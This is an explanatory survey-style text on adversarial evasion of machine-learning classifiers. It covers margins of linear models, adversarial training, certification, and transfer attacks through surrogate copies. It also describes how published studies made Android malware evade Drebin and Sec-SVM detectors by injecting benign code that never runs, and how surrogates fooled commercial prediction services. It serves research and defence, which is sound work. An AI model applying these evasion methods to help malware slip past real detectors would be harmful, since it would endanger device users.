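The tilted classifier is also vulnerable in the sense that counts as evasion. If only x₁ determines the true class, an attacker can change x₂ freely without changing the true answer. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) analyses linear models under a restriction of this kind. In the simplest case, where the true answer depends on a linear score with weights w⋆ and the attacker must leave that score unchanged, the largest possible shift in the model's score is

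ε × (the smallest value of ‖w − κw⋆‖* over all numbers κ)

The attacker can exploit only the part of w that is not a multiple of w⋆. In the example, w⋆ is (1, 0), and the remaining part for the tilted classifier is (0, 10), which gives a margin of 0.1. For the upright classifier, nothing remains, so no change to the input can flip its output without also changing the true answer.

Extending the linear explanation to neural networks has attracted separate criticism. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the linear pieces of a network along the path from an image to its adversarial version and found many. Fast gradient sign method directions tended to cross more pieces than random directions did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. The result rules out exact linearity, but a function with many pieces can still be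 roughly linear if neighbouring pieces have similar slopes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) raises a more damaging objection, citing earlier work in which less linear classifiers were no more robust.

Goodfellow and colleagues also claim that linear models lack the capacity to resist adversarial inputs, because their scores cannot stay constant around each training point while differing between points. But robustness only requires the predicted class to stay constant, not the score. The upright classifier above predicts the same class after any change shorter than 1. Whether a linear model can achieve this depends on the task. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) derives upper limits on the robustness of linear classifiers at a given error rate, and describes tasks on which a linear classifier can be accurate but cannot be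 robust to small changes.

### What a weight penalty does to the margin

Training usually includes regularisation, a penalty on large weights. The penalty affects robustness because training also requires the scores to stay large. Shrinking the weights alone does not make a model more robust, because halving w and b leaves the decision boundary unchanged.

Suppose training requires every positive example to score at least 1 and every negative example to score −1 or less. Every margin is then at least 1/‖w‖*, so the classifier with the smallest dual norm has the largest guaranteed margin. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) uses this earlier result to identify the most robust linear classifier for any given distance. In the two-feature example, the penalty rules out the tilted classifier because a classifier that uses only x₁ meets the requirement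 with smaller weights.

Real classes usually overlap, so no linear classifier gets every training point right. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved a related result for this case. A support vector machine (SVM) uses the hinge loss, which is zero once an example scores at least 1 on the correct side and otherwise rises by one for each point of score it falls short. Suppose an adversary may move the m training points by a combined distance of c. The weights that minimise the worst total loss are the same weights that minimise

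c‖w‖* + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

The first term is a penalty on the weights, and the second is the ordinary training loss on unaltered data. Moving a point by a distance d can raise the loss by at most d‖w‖*, so an adversary with a total budget c can add at most c‖w‖*. Spending the whole budget on one misclassified point achieves this maximum, because any drop in that point's score raises its loss. The proof assumes that the classes overlap, which guarantees that such a point exists.

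The budget in this theorem differs from the one in an evasion attack, where every input gets its own ε. For individual budgets, Goodfellow and colleagues give a formula for logistic regression under a cap on the largest single change:

loss = ln(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. In the three-feature model with ε = 0.1, the attack reduces the correct class's lead by 0.35 for every input. At (1, 0, 0), this raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.42. For a positive input with a score of 10, the loss rises only from 0.00005 to 0.00006. Training on the worst case therefore does little to shrink the weights once the model is confident, whereas an ordinary weight penalty shrinks them just as strongly however confident the model is.

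The best penalty depends on how the attacker can change the input. Compare two invented models with 100 features. One puts a weight of 1 on a single feature and zero on the rest, while the other puts 0.1 on every feature. The weight vectors have the same Euclidean length. For an input that scores 1 under both, the margins are:

| Distance | All weight on one feature | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
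| Largest single change | 1 | 0.1 |
| Euclidean length | 1 | 1 |
| Total absolute change | 1 | 10 |

Sparse weights, most of which are zero, make a linear model more robust to an attacker who changes every feature slightly, because most of the changes have no effect. They make it less robust to an attacker who changes a few features a lot, because changing one important feature may be enough to evade the model. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights favours sparse weights, while a penalty on the largest weight favours equal ones. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) proposes a weighted average of the two penalties, which lets the owner trade sparsity for security against attacks on a few features.

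Sparse data can also help. In *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) defended a linear digit classifier against small changes to every pixel by first making each image's representation sparse.

### An evenly weighted malware detector

Malware authors usually face the second kind of limit. An Android app either requests a permission or doesn't, so an attacker cannot change that feature by 0.01, and each change to a working program risks breaking it. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) therefore presents a linear detector with evenly spread weights.

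Sec-SVM is a modified version of Drebin, a detector that lists an app's permissions, system calls, network addresses and similar features, and classifies the list with a linear SVM. Sec-SVM is trained the same way but limits the size of each weight. With only the 10,000 most informative yes/no features kept, the largest absolute weight averaged 0.5 in Sec-SVM and about 2.5 in the plain SVM. If both models gave an app a score of 3.2, an attacker would have to change at least two features to evade the plain SVM and at least seven to evade Sec-SVM.

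Demontis and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew all the weights. The attacker went through the features from the largest absolute weight to the smallest, adding those that counted as benign and removing those that counted as malicious, except where removal would break the app. Each detector's threshold was set so that it falsely flagged 1% of benign apps. Changing two features lowered the plain SVM's detection rate to 60%, while lowering Sec-SVM's to the same level took fifteen changes. Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected only slightly less malware than the plain SVM.

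However, they changed lists of features and did not build the altered apps. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, modified real malware from a collection of about 170,000 apps. Their attack copies code from benign apps into the malware behind conditions that are never true, so the code adds features that the detector uses but never runs on the phone. The attacker knows the detector's weights and keeps adding code until the score crosses the boundary. Every app that the tool managed to build evaded its detector, whether that was a plain SVM or Sec-SVM. Evading Sec-SVM requires changing more features, but that gives little protection when the attacker can add them in bulk.

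Sec-SVM also lost more accuracy in this experiment. Before any attack, the plain SVM detected 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, while Sec-SVM detected only 4,108. Part of the gap could reflect different false-alarm rates, which Demontis and colleagues had held equal.

McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, tested both detectors on newer apps, from a collection dated 2021 to 2024. Their attackers saw only labels from the target and had 20 queries per app. They planned their changes on a surrogate of the same type as the target, trained on different apps. All of them chose from the same pieces of benign code, so the results show how much the choice matters:

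| How the attacker chooses code to add | Evades plain SVM | Evades Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks pieces by their effect on the surrogate's score | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| Follows a policy learned by trial and error (REPLICANT) | 99.1% | 98.2% |
| Tries random pieces and keeps those that lower the surrogate's score | 84.0% | 73.5% |
| Searches a tree of possible changes, guided by the surrogate's score | 73.5% | 53.6% |
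| Chooses at random | 74.2% | 54.3% |

Evenly distributed weights reduced the success of the weaker attacks by 10 to 20 percentage points but made almost no difference to the strongest ones. The learned policy also did no better than simple ranking. This is expected from the theory of linear models, because the attacker can already see from the surrogate's weights which pieces will help most.

These success rates may overstate how often working malware would evade detection. Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) found in *DroidBreaker* that copying code between apps often produces an app that can't be built or doesn't work properly. Earlier studies missed many such failures because they checked little more than whether the app installed and started. McFadden and colleagues use the same kind of code copying and calculate its effect on the features, so the criticism may also apply to their figures.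 But Scano and colleagues also built an attack that makes smaller changes and compares the app's behaviour before and after, and it still achieved high evasion rates against four detectors.

If an attacker can change enough features, no choice of weights will protect a classifier. Demontis and colleagues simulated an attacker who made malware resemble benign apps as closely as possible. After many changes, the two kinds of app had nearly the same features, and no classifier could have separated them reliably. They concluded that designers also need features that are harder for an attacker to manipulate.

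## Are complex models harder to evade than simple ones?

Complex models are not reliably harder to evade than simple ones. With ordinary training, some are easier to fool than a linear classifier and some are harder. Adversarial training, or training a model on inputs altered to fool it, can make a large network far more robust, although it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Proving a complex model's robustness also takes much more work than proving a linear model's.

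### When the boundary is not flat

In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard use a task small enough to work through by hand. The classifier has to tell whether an image shows a vertical or a horizontal line. In the smallest version, the image has four pixels, so the line fills one column or one row. Line pixels have a value of 1 and background pixels 0, except that every pixel is 0.05 higher in the vertical images and 0.05 lower in the horizontal ones.

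A linear classifier can get every image right by checking whether the pixels add up to more than 2, but this measures only brightness. An attacker can reach the decision boundary by lowering each pixel of a vertical image by 0.05, a change with a Euclidean length of just 0.1.

A quadratic classifier, which multiplies pairs of pixels, can detect the direction of the line:

score = (top left − bottom right) × (bottom left − top right)

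For a vertical line, both differences are 1 or both are −1, so the score is 1. For a horizontal line, they have opposite signs, so the score is −1. The extra brightness cancels out. To reach the boundary, the attacker has to make one of the differences zero. The smallest such change moves that difference's two pixels towards each other by 0.5 each. Its length is 0.71, so the margin is seven times the linear classifier's.

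The gradient now depends on the image. If the line is in the left column, an attacker following the gradient darkens the left column and brightens the right one. If the line is in the right column, the gradient points the opposite way, so a gradient step that lowers one vertical image's score raises the other's.

One long step along the gradient also fails. If the attacker changes all four pixels of the left-column image by t, the score becomes (1 − 2t)², which is never negative. It falls to zero at t = 0.5, where all the pixels are equally bright, and then rises again as the line reappears in the right column.

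Taking many short steps from exactly this image doesn't help either, because all four pixels keep moving at the same rate. But if the attacker first adds a little random noise, one difference changes sign before the other and the classifier labels the image "horizontal". Projected gradient descent often starts from a random point near the original input, which avoids problems like this one.

Larger models can have much more irregular boundaries. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) cites earlier arguments that, where they do, a small change to the input can greatly change the gradient's direction.

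### Good attacks without the best one

For a linear model, a formula gives the smallest change that moves an input across the decision boundary, but no known method finds that change quickly for every tree ensemble. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph prove that even finding any input that an ensemble assigns to a given class is NP-complete, so nobody knows how to do it efficiently in every case.

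Their proof turns a logic puzzle into an ensemble of trees. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and a solution must satisfy all of them. Each condition becomes a tree that returns 1 if the condition holds and −n if it fails, where n is the number of conditions. With 13 conditions, one failure contributes −13, and the other 12 trees add at most 12. The ensemble's total is therefore positive only for an input that solves the puzzle.

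This is a worst case, and an attacker needs only a change within the budget, not the smallest possible one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much worse an attacker does by settling for whatever a gradient search finds. They started projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points around the same image and repeated this for several images. The searches ended at many different altered images, about as far apart as random points, but the model's loss on them was very similar. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that a few much better attacks could still exist, but repeated searches did not find them.

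The number of attack steps mattered more. On a network trained to resist attacks, accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs was 56.1% after a one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps and 45.8% after twenty. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, later tested the same training method with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that includes a black-box one. Accuracy was only slightly lower, at 44.04%.

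### Seven models on one task

Kantchelian and colleagues also compared model families by training seven models to distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s, tuning each for the lowest test error. They then took 100 test images that all seven classified correctly and looked for the smallest change to each image that would make each model misclassify it.

| Model | Test error | Smallest change found |
|---|---|---|
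| Linear, penalty on absolute weights | 1.5% | Optimal |
| Linear, penalty on squared weights | 1.5% | Optimal |
| 1,000 boosted trees | 0.25% | Optimal |
| Random forest of 80 trees | 0.20% | Optimal |
| Two groups of 30 linear classifiers | 0.20% | Optimal |
| Network with three hidden layers | 0.25% | Best effort |
| Support vector machine with an RBF kernel | 0.25% | Best effort |

A support vector machine with an RBF kernel classifies an input by its distance from stored training examples. The model with two groups of linear classifiers scores each class by the highest output among the classifiers in that class's group.

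Gradient-based attacks don't work on trees, so the team wrote the attack as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose an ensemble of loan trees tests whether income is above 60, whether it is above 90 and whether debt is above 20. The program has a yes/no variable for each test and a variable for each leaf. Its constraints keep the tests consistent (an income above 90 is also above 60), select exactly one leaf per tree, and require that leaf to match the tests on the path to it. Another constraint requires the selected leaves' values to add up to the opposite decision.

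The solver then looks for the solution closest to the original input. It doesn't have to try every possible income, because the output changes only at thresholds. If an applicant with an income of 50 has to get above 60, the smallest change raises it to just above 60. When the solver finishes, it guarantees that no smaller change works.

The two tree ensembles were the easiest models to evade under all four distances (L0, L1, L2 and L∞), even though the linear models made at least six times as many errors on ordinary images. Under L1 and L2, negligible changes were enough to evade the ensembles. The RBF support vector machine appeared to be the hardest to evade, while the network and the groups of linear classifiers performed about equally. Of the two linear models, the one with a penalty on absolute weights was much easier to evade because it concentrated its weight on fewer pixels.

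The method favours the network and the RBF support vector machine, because a better search might find smaller changes that evade them. The results for the other models are exact, so this bias does not affect the comparison between trees and linear models. The trees' poor results also count against the linear explanation of adversarial inputs, since tree ensembles are extremely non-linear.

The team then hardened the boosted trees with what they call adversarial boosting. Boosting adds one tree at a time, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Before adding each tree, the team altered all 11,876 training images to fool the current ensemble, changing at most 28 of each image's 784 pixels, and added the altered images to the training data with their correct labels. Over 1,000 rounds, this produced more than 11 million altered images.

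The exact solver would have been far too slow for this, so they used a greedy search that changes the most useful pixel at each step. To find that pixel, the search goes down each tree once, recording which leaves a change to one pixel could reach and how much each leaf would add to the total. It skips any branch that would require changing two pixels.

Hardening had mixed results. The hardened trees were more robust than the RBF support vector machine when measured by the number of pixels changed, and their test error fell slightly, to 0.20%, but they needed six levels of tests instead of four. The hardened trees were also easier to evade than the original trees under the other three distances. Training against an attacker who changes a few pixels a lot had made the model more sensitive to small changes across many pixels.

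### What flexibility makes possible

The digit comparison shows which models happened to be robust after ordinary training. Fawzi and colleagues instead ask how robust any model in a family could be. For a linear classifier and two equally common classes, they prove that

average margin ≤ ½ × ‖m₁ − m₂‖ + 4MR

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average inputs of the two classes, R is the classifier's error rate, and every input has a Euclidean length of at most M. If the classes have nearly the same average, a linear classifier can be accurate or robust but not both. It can always be made robust by sacrificing accuracy, for example by giving every input the same label.

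In the four-pixel task, the average vertical image and the average horizontal image differ by 0.1 at each pixel. The distance between them is 0.2, so the limit for an error-free linear classifier is 0.1. The classifier that adds up the pixels reaches this limit, so no training method could improve on it.

For a quadratic classifier with score xᵀAx, where A is a table of weights for pairs of pixels, the limit is

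average margin ≤ 2 × √(KD + 2MKR)

D measures how much the classes differ in the average products of their pixels, so it can be large even if the classes have the same average pixel values. K measures how lopsided A is between positive and negative scores, and is 1 for the classifier in the example. The limit in that example is about 2.2, well above the actual margin of 0.71. A high limit means the family might contain a robust model, but doesn't guarantee that training will find one.

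Fawzi and colleagues then trained support vector machines of increasing flexibility on two real tasks, telling 4s from 5s and telling aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10 photographs. They scaled every image to a Euclidean length of 1.

| Model | Digits: test error | Digits: average margin | Photographs: test error | Photographs: average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
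| Quadratic | 1.0% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15.0% | 0.04 |
| RBF, wide kernel | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16.0% | 0.04 |
| RBF, narrow kernel | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

On the digits, the more flexible models were more accurate and had larger margins. The RBF model with the narrow kernel, which allows a more detailed boundary, had four times the linear model's margin. On the photographs, flexibility reduced the error but hardly changed the margin. The nearest image of the other class was on average 0.39 away, so even the largest margin, 0.06, was small by comparison. The true margins could be smaller, since the search was not guaranteed to find the closest adversarial input.

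Results for neural networks were similar. Fawzi and colleagues trained three convolutional networks on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and stopped training each at about 35% error, so that differences in accuracy would not affect the comparison. Going from one hidden layer to two made the network clearly more robust, but a third layer added little. Making a one-layer network wider had almost no effect. VGG-16 and VGG-19, two much deeper networks for ImageNet photographs, were about equally fragile. Changes with a norm of about 0.3% of the image's norm were enough to fool either.

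Neither accuracy nor size protects a network much by default. RobustBench includes a WideResNet-28-10, a large convolutional network, that was trained in the ordinary way and classifies 94.78% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. It classifies none correctly when AutoAttack can change each colour value by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range.

### Why adversarial training needs capacity

Adversarial training looks for parameters θ that give a low loss even after the best allowed attack on each training input:

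minimise over θ: the average of [ the maximum over allowed changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the evasion attack, and the outer minimum is training. In practice, the trainer uses projected gradient descent to alter each batch of examples, then updates the parameters on the altered examples.

Classifying examples correctly under attack can require a more complicated boundary than ordinary accuracy does. Suppose there are two positive examples at (0, 1) and (4, 1) and a negative example at (2, 0.5). The horizontal line at height 0.75 separates them. If an attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.4, the positive examples can move down to a height of 0.6, and the negative one can move up to 0.9. To classify them all correctly, the boundary has to stay below 0.6 at both ends and rise above 0.9 in the middle, which no straight line can do. A network can bend its boundary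 this way only if it has enough neurons.

Mądry and colleagues tested whether larger networks are harder to evade by repeatedly doubling the size of a small network that classifies digits. When they trained small versions against projected gradient descent, the networks gave every image the same label, even though ordinary training would have made them accurate. Larger versions learned to resist the attack, and the loss on attacked images kept falling as the networks grew. The attack used in training also mattered. When attacks could change each image by a large amount, networks trained on one-step attacks learned to handle the narrow set of images those attacks produce but remained defenceless against projected gradient descent.

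On CIFAR-10, a standard network made ten times wider reached 95.2% accuracy on ordinary images when trained without attacks. With adversarial training, it reached 87.3% on ordinary images and 45.8% under attack.

Other researchers disputed the role of capacity. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) varied the number of filters in a convolutional network and found that larger versions resisted gradient-based attacks better. But the larger versions showed no real gain against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses optimisation to find a small input change that causes a misclassification. This result is a good reason to judge robustness by more than one kind of attack. It does not contradict the finding that adversarial training fails in networks that are too small.

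*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) goes further and calls surplus capacity a liability. It argues that Mądry and colleagues' trained networks left capacity unused, and cites a much simpler classifier that is unaffected by adversarial inputs when suitably regularised. That classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest average. With two classes its boundary is flat, so Fawzi and colleagues' limit for linear classifiers applies. For their photographs, the limit for an error-free linear classifier was only 0.06. The example therefore shows that a simple model can be robust on an easy task, but not that a simple model can be both accurate and robust on a hard one.

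### The most robust image classifiers

Later results support the claim that higher capacity helps when training is adversarial. RobustBench lists three networks, each trained with the same method on CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) and a million synthetic images.

| Network, from smallest to largest | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 56.87% | 28.50% |
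| WideResNet-28-10 | 62.41% | 32.06% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 63.56% | 34.64% |

Robustness depends on training as well as size. A later method trained the middle-sized network with 50 million synthetic images and reached 38.77% accuracy under attack, well above the larger network in the table.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, set RobustBench's 186 adversarially trained models beside ordinary classifiers. The most robust model for each task had these results:

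| Task and budget | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best ordinary accuracy of any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per colour value | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per colour value | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per colour value | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

All four are large networks, and the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Even the best CIFAR-10 model gets about a quarter of the images wrong when an attacker changes each colour value by at most 3% of its range. The ImageNet figure looks better than the CIFAR-100 figure, but the ImageNet attacker can change each value by only half as much.

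Some of these records may be too high. All four models use MeanSparse, a step added after training that suppresses small variations inside the network. For CIFAR-100, RobustBench reports that an attack adapted to MeanSparse lowers accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%. The same network without MeanSparse keeps 42.66% accuracy against the strongest known attack, so MeanSparse may not have made the network more robust.

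Adversarial training still substantially reduces ordinary accuracy. The best ordinary models often use different architectures, so Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same architecture where published figures existed. For the attacks on each colour value, the robust models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The accuracies come from different sources, so differences in training recipes may explain part of the gap.

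### Proving that no attack exists

Accuracy under AutoAttack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack could lower it. A certificate proves that no change within the perturbation budget will alter the model's prediction. For a linear model, the margin formula gives an exact certificate with very little computation.

A single decision tree is also easy to certify. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, so the owner can calculate the distance from an applicant to every box with a different class and take the smallest. An ensemble's decision depends on combinations of leaves from different trees, and there can be an enormous number of them. The mixed-integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues could still calculate exact margins for their ordinary boosted trees, but for the hardened trees it had not finished after a day on a six-core processor. The robustness they report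 for the hardened trees is therefore based on the best attack found in an hour and could be too high.

A ReLU network is linear as long as none of its neurons switches on or off, so one exact method is to check every combination of neuron states. Two neurons have at most four combinations, but 100 neurons could have 2¹⁰⁰. A cheaper method calculates a range for each neuron and combines the ranges. The small network from the extraction example shows how this works:

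f = 1 + 3 · max(0, x + 2y − 4) − 2 · max(0, 3x − y − 3)

At the input (2, 2) the score is 5. Suppose the attacker may change x and y by up to 0.4 each. The first neuron's output then lies between 0.8 and 3.2, and the second's between 0 and 2.6. The lowest score consistent with these ranges is 1 + 3 × 0.8 − 2 × 2.6 = −1.8, so the method cannot rule out a successful attack.

In fact, the lowest score the attacker can achieve is 0.6, and the answer never changes. The bound is too pessimistic because it combines the lowest output of the first neuron, which requires x = 1.6, with the highest output of the second, which requires x = 2.4. Dividing the range of x into five equal slices and bounding each one separately proves that the network is safe here. But using five slices for each of the 784 pixels in a digit image would create 5⁷⁸⁴ pieces to check.

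## How does a copy help an attacker evade the original?

A copy gives the attacker gradients, which black-box access to the original doesn't provide. The attacker knows every parameter of the copy, so they can run a white-box attack on it and then send the resulting input to the original. The attack succeeds if it transfers, meaning that the input also fools the original.

A surrogate mainly reduces the number of queries an attacker has to send to the target. Estimating a digit classifier's gradient from its confidence scores takes 785 queries, one for the original image and one for each of its 784 pixels, and an iterated attack needs a new gradient at every step. With a surrogate, the attacker can take any number of steps on any number of images without querying the target. A surrogate can also supply a gradient where the target has none. For example, a logistic regression fitted to a decision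 tree's labels has a slope everywhere.

### How much of an attack transfers

Write g for the target's input gradient at some input and ĝ for the surrogate's. A small change δ raises the target's loss by roughly δ · g, but the attacker cannot see g and has to choose δ from ĝ. With a Euclidean budget of ε, the attacker takes a step of that length along ĝ:

δ = ε · ĝ / ‖ĝ‖

The target's loss then rises by roughly

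δ · g = ε · (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε × ‖g‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive this estimate and call cos θ the gradient alignment. With an alignment of 1, the transferred change does as much damage as a white-box attack. With an alignment of zero it has almost no effect, and with a negative alignment it lowers the target's loss. The length of ĝ cancels out, so only its direction matters.

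Take the three-feature linear model again, with weights (2, −1, 0.5). At the input (1, 0, 0), its score is 1 and its Euclidean margin is 0.436. Suppose an attacker has a rough copy with weights (1.5, −1, 1). The alignment is 4.5 / (2.29 × 2.06), or about 0.953. For a linear target, the attacker has to move the input by

margin / cos θ = 0.436 / 0.953 ≈ 0.458

The copy's weights are visibly wrong, but the attack needs a change only 5% longer than the best one.

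If the attacker's budget limits how much any one feature can change, only the signs of the copy's weights matter. The rough copy has all three signs right, so a sign step on it is the best possible attack on the target. If the third sign were wrong, each feature would have to change by 0.4 instead of 0.286.

An attacker with an exact copy of a linear model can put its weights into the margin formula and get the smallest successful change for any input. A rough copy does not show exactly when an input has crossed the target's boundary, so the attacker does better to use the whole perturbation budget. Demontis and colleagues therefore look for the input that the copy misclassifies with the highest confidence, rather than the nearest one that it misclassifies.

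### Simple surrogates and complex targets

Demontis and colleagues tested the estimate on models that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 others, and never queried the target. The models were linear SVMs, SVMs with an RBF kernel, logistic regressions, ridge classifiers (another linear model), networks with two hidden layers, and random forests of 30 trees. They trained a strongly and a weakly regularised version of each, regularising the forests by limiting tree depth. They call the weakly regularised version more complex, so "complexity" here means how freely a given type of model can fit its training data, not whether the model is linear or a network.

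They first attacked the targets directly, leaving out the forests because forests have no gradients. For every other type of model, the weakly regularised version had larger input gradients and was easier to evade.

Gradient size is a poor way to compare how easily different types of model can be evaded. The weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients but was not the easiest model to evade. One reason is that scaling up a linear model's weights enlarges its gradients without moving its decision boundary. The non-linear models tended to be harder to evade than the linear ones.

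When Demontis and colleagues used the models as surrogates, attacks built on the strongly regularised versions transferred better on average, even when they trained the surrogates on only a fifth of the images. They attribute this to the shape of the loss. A weakly regularised model's loss has many small bumps, whose positions depend on its training examples. A gradient attack climbs the nearest bump, but a target trained on other examples may have no bump there. The team retrained each surrogate on ten different training sets to measure how much its loss varied, and found that attacks built on the surrogates with the most variable loss transferred worst.

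A strongly regularised surrogate has a smoother loss, so the attacker has to change the image more to fool it, but the change is more likely to fool other models too. Gradient alignment also predicted transfer well. The more closely a surrogate's gradients matched the target's, the closer the transferred attack came to doing as much damage as a white-box attack. Attackers can't measure this alignment in advance, though, because they would need the target's gradients.

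A surrogate's own robustness seems to matter less. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers by accuracy under AutoAttack and used one from each tenth of the ranking as a surrogate. The correlation between a surrogate's robustness and how well attacks transferred from it lay between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on the attack. With only ten surrogates, the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

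Attacks built on most of the surrogates could fool the random forests with small changes. Demontis and colleagues inspected the trees and found one that labelled an image "8" if a certain pixel was above 0.002 and "9" otherwise. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Tree training picks thresholds from values in the data, so if a pixel is usually black in one class, its threshold can be very close to zero. An attack limited by Euclidean distance changes almost every pixel, so it will probably cross at least one such threshold in each tree.

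The forests did much better in a second test, on Android malware. Each detector used 5,000 yes/no features, and the attacker could add up to 30 features to an app but remove none. Such a small number of changes rarely affected every tree in the forest. The other main results were the same as for the digits. The team used photographs of faces only to study poisoning, in which the attacker plants altered examples in the training data. In the poisoning tests, the best surrogates usually had about as much regularisation as the target.

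The results mean that an attacker does not have to match the target's complexity to evade it, since a strongly regularised linear model can be a good surrogate for a neural network. They also mean that a flexible model trained with little regularisation is easier to attack. But the experiments used small models and two-class tasks, and non-linear models still had some advantage over linear ones.

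### Transfer between different kinds of model

Earlier work had shown that changes can transfer between very different models. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained a logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier (which labels an image by finding the most similar training images) and a convolutional network on all ten digits. They altered test images to fool each model, then gave the altered images to all five models and to an ensemble that took their majority vote.

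Of the images made for the logistic regression, the SVM misclassified 91.43%, the tree 87.42% and the ensemble 44.14%. The tree was the most vulnerable target, misclassifying between 47.20% and 89.29% of images depending on which model they were made for. The network was the most resistant, at 0.82% to 38.27%, and the nearest-neighbour classifier also resisted changes made for other kinds of model. Images made for the tree are a weaker test, because the attack on trees changed them only about a tenth as much as the other attacks did.

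Papernot and colleagues also trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 images. Changes transferred between logistic regressions at least 94% of the time and between networks at least 49% of the time. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of research on adversarial inputs, illustrates why linear models are so alike. Two logistic regressions trained on different sets of 3s and 7s learned similar weights, and so had similar gradients.

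These results give some support to the common claim, since the network was harder to attack from outside than the linear models. However, the decision tree was the easiest to attack, even though its output is far less smooth than a linear model's.

The team then attacked a digit classifier that Amazon's prediction service had trained for them. Starting from 100 images, they trained surrogates on the service's labels and altered 10,000 test images by up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how many of these images the service misclassified:

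| Surrogate | 800 queries | 6,400 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 96.19% | 96.43% |
| Neural network | 87.44% | 96.78% |

The service misclassified about 8% of unaltered digits, so the attack did not cause all of these errors. Papernot and colleagues later worked out that Amazon's model was itself a logistic regression, which probably explains why the simpler surrogate did better with few queries. The difference disappeared with more queries. A logistic regression surrogate also fooled Google's service on 88.94% of images after 800 queries. Google had not disclosed what kind of model it used.

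### Does higher fidelity mean better transfer?

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* holds that transfer improves as the surrogate learns the target's decision boundary more accurately. In a simple case, one can calculate by how much. Suppose the target and the copy are both linear, both boundaries pass through the centre of the data, and the inputs spread equally in all directions. The two models then disagree on a share θ/180° of inputs, so fidelity determines alignment:

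| Fidelity | Angle between the weights | Alignment | Change needed, relative to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 3.6° | 0.998 | 1.002 |
| 90% | 18° | 0.951 | 1.05 |
| 75% | 45° | 0.707 | 1.41 |
| 67% | 60° | 0.5 | 2 |

Going from 75% to 90% fidelity helps the attacker considerably, but going from 90% to 98% hardly matters.

Real data do not spread equally in all directions, so fidelity can be misleading. Suppose the target is the tilted classifier from the earlier two-feature example, with score x₁ + 10x₂, and the copy is the upright one, with score x₁. Fidelity on the data is 100%, but the alignment is only about 0.1. An attacker who follows the copy must change the input by 1, about ten times the target's margin, because the data do not show how the target responds to x₂.

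Experiments on networks also show that fidelity and transfer do not always increase together. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) copied networks that classify digits and traffic signs, using roughly 100,000 queries that returned only labels. They then altered images to make the target return a particular wrong class, which is harder than causing any wrong answer at all. Papernot's method creates queries by moving earlier images one step in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss. Juuti and colleagues instead created queries by moving images towards randomly chosen classes in many small steps, or by shifting the brightness of each colour at random. They also tuned the surrogates' training.

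| Target and query method | Fidelity | Images given the chosen wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, Papernot's method | 95.1% | 10.6% |
| Digits, towards random classes | 97.9% | 39.3% |
| Traffic signs, Papernot's method | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| Traffic signs, towards random classes | 47.6% | 84.8% |
| Traffic signs, random colour shifts | 62.5% | 27.5% |

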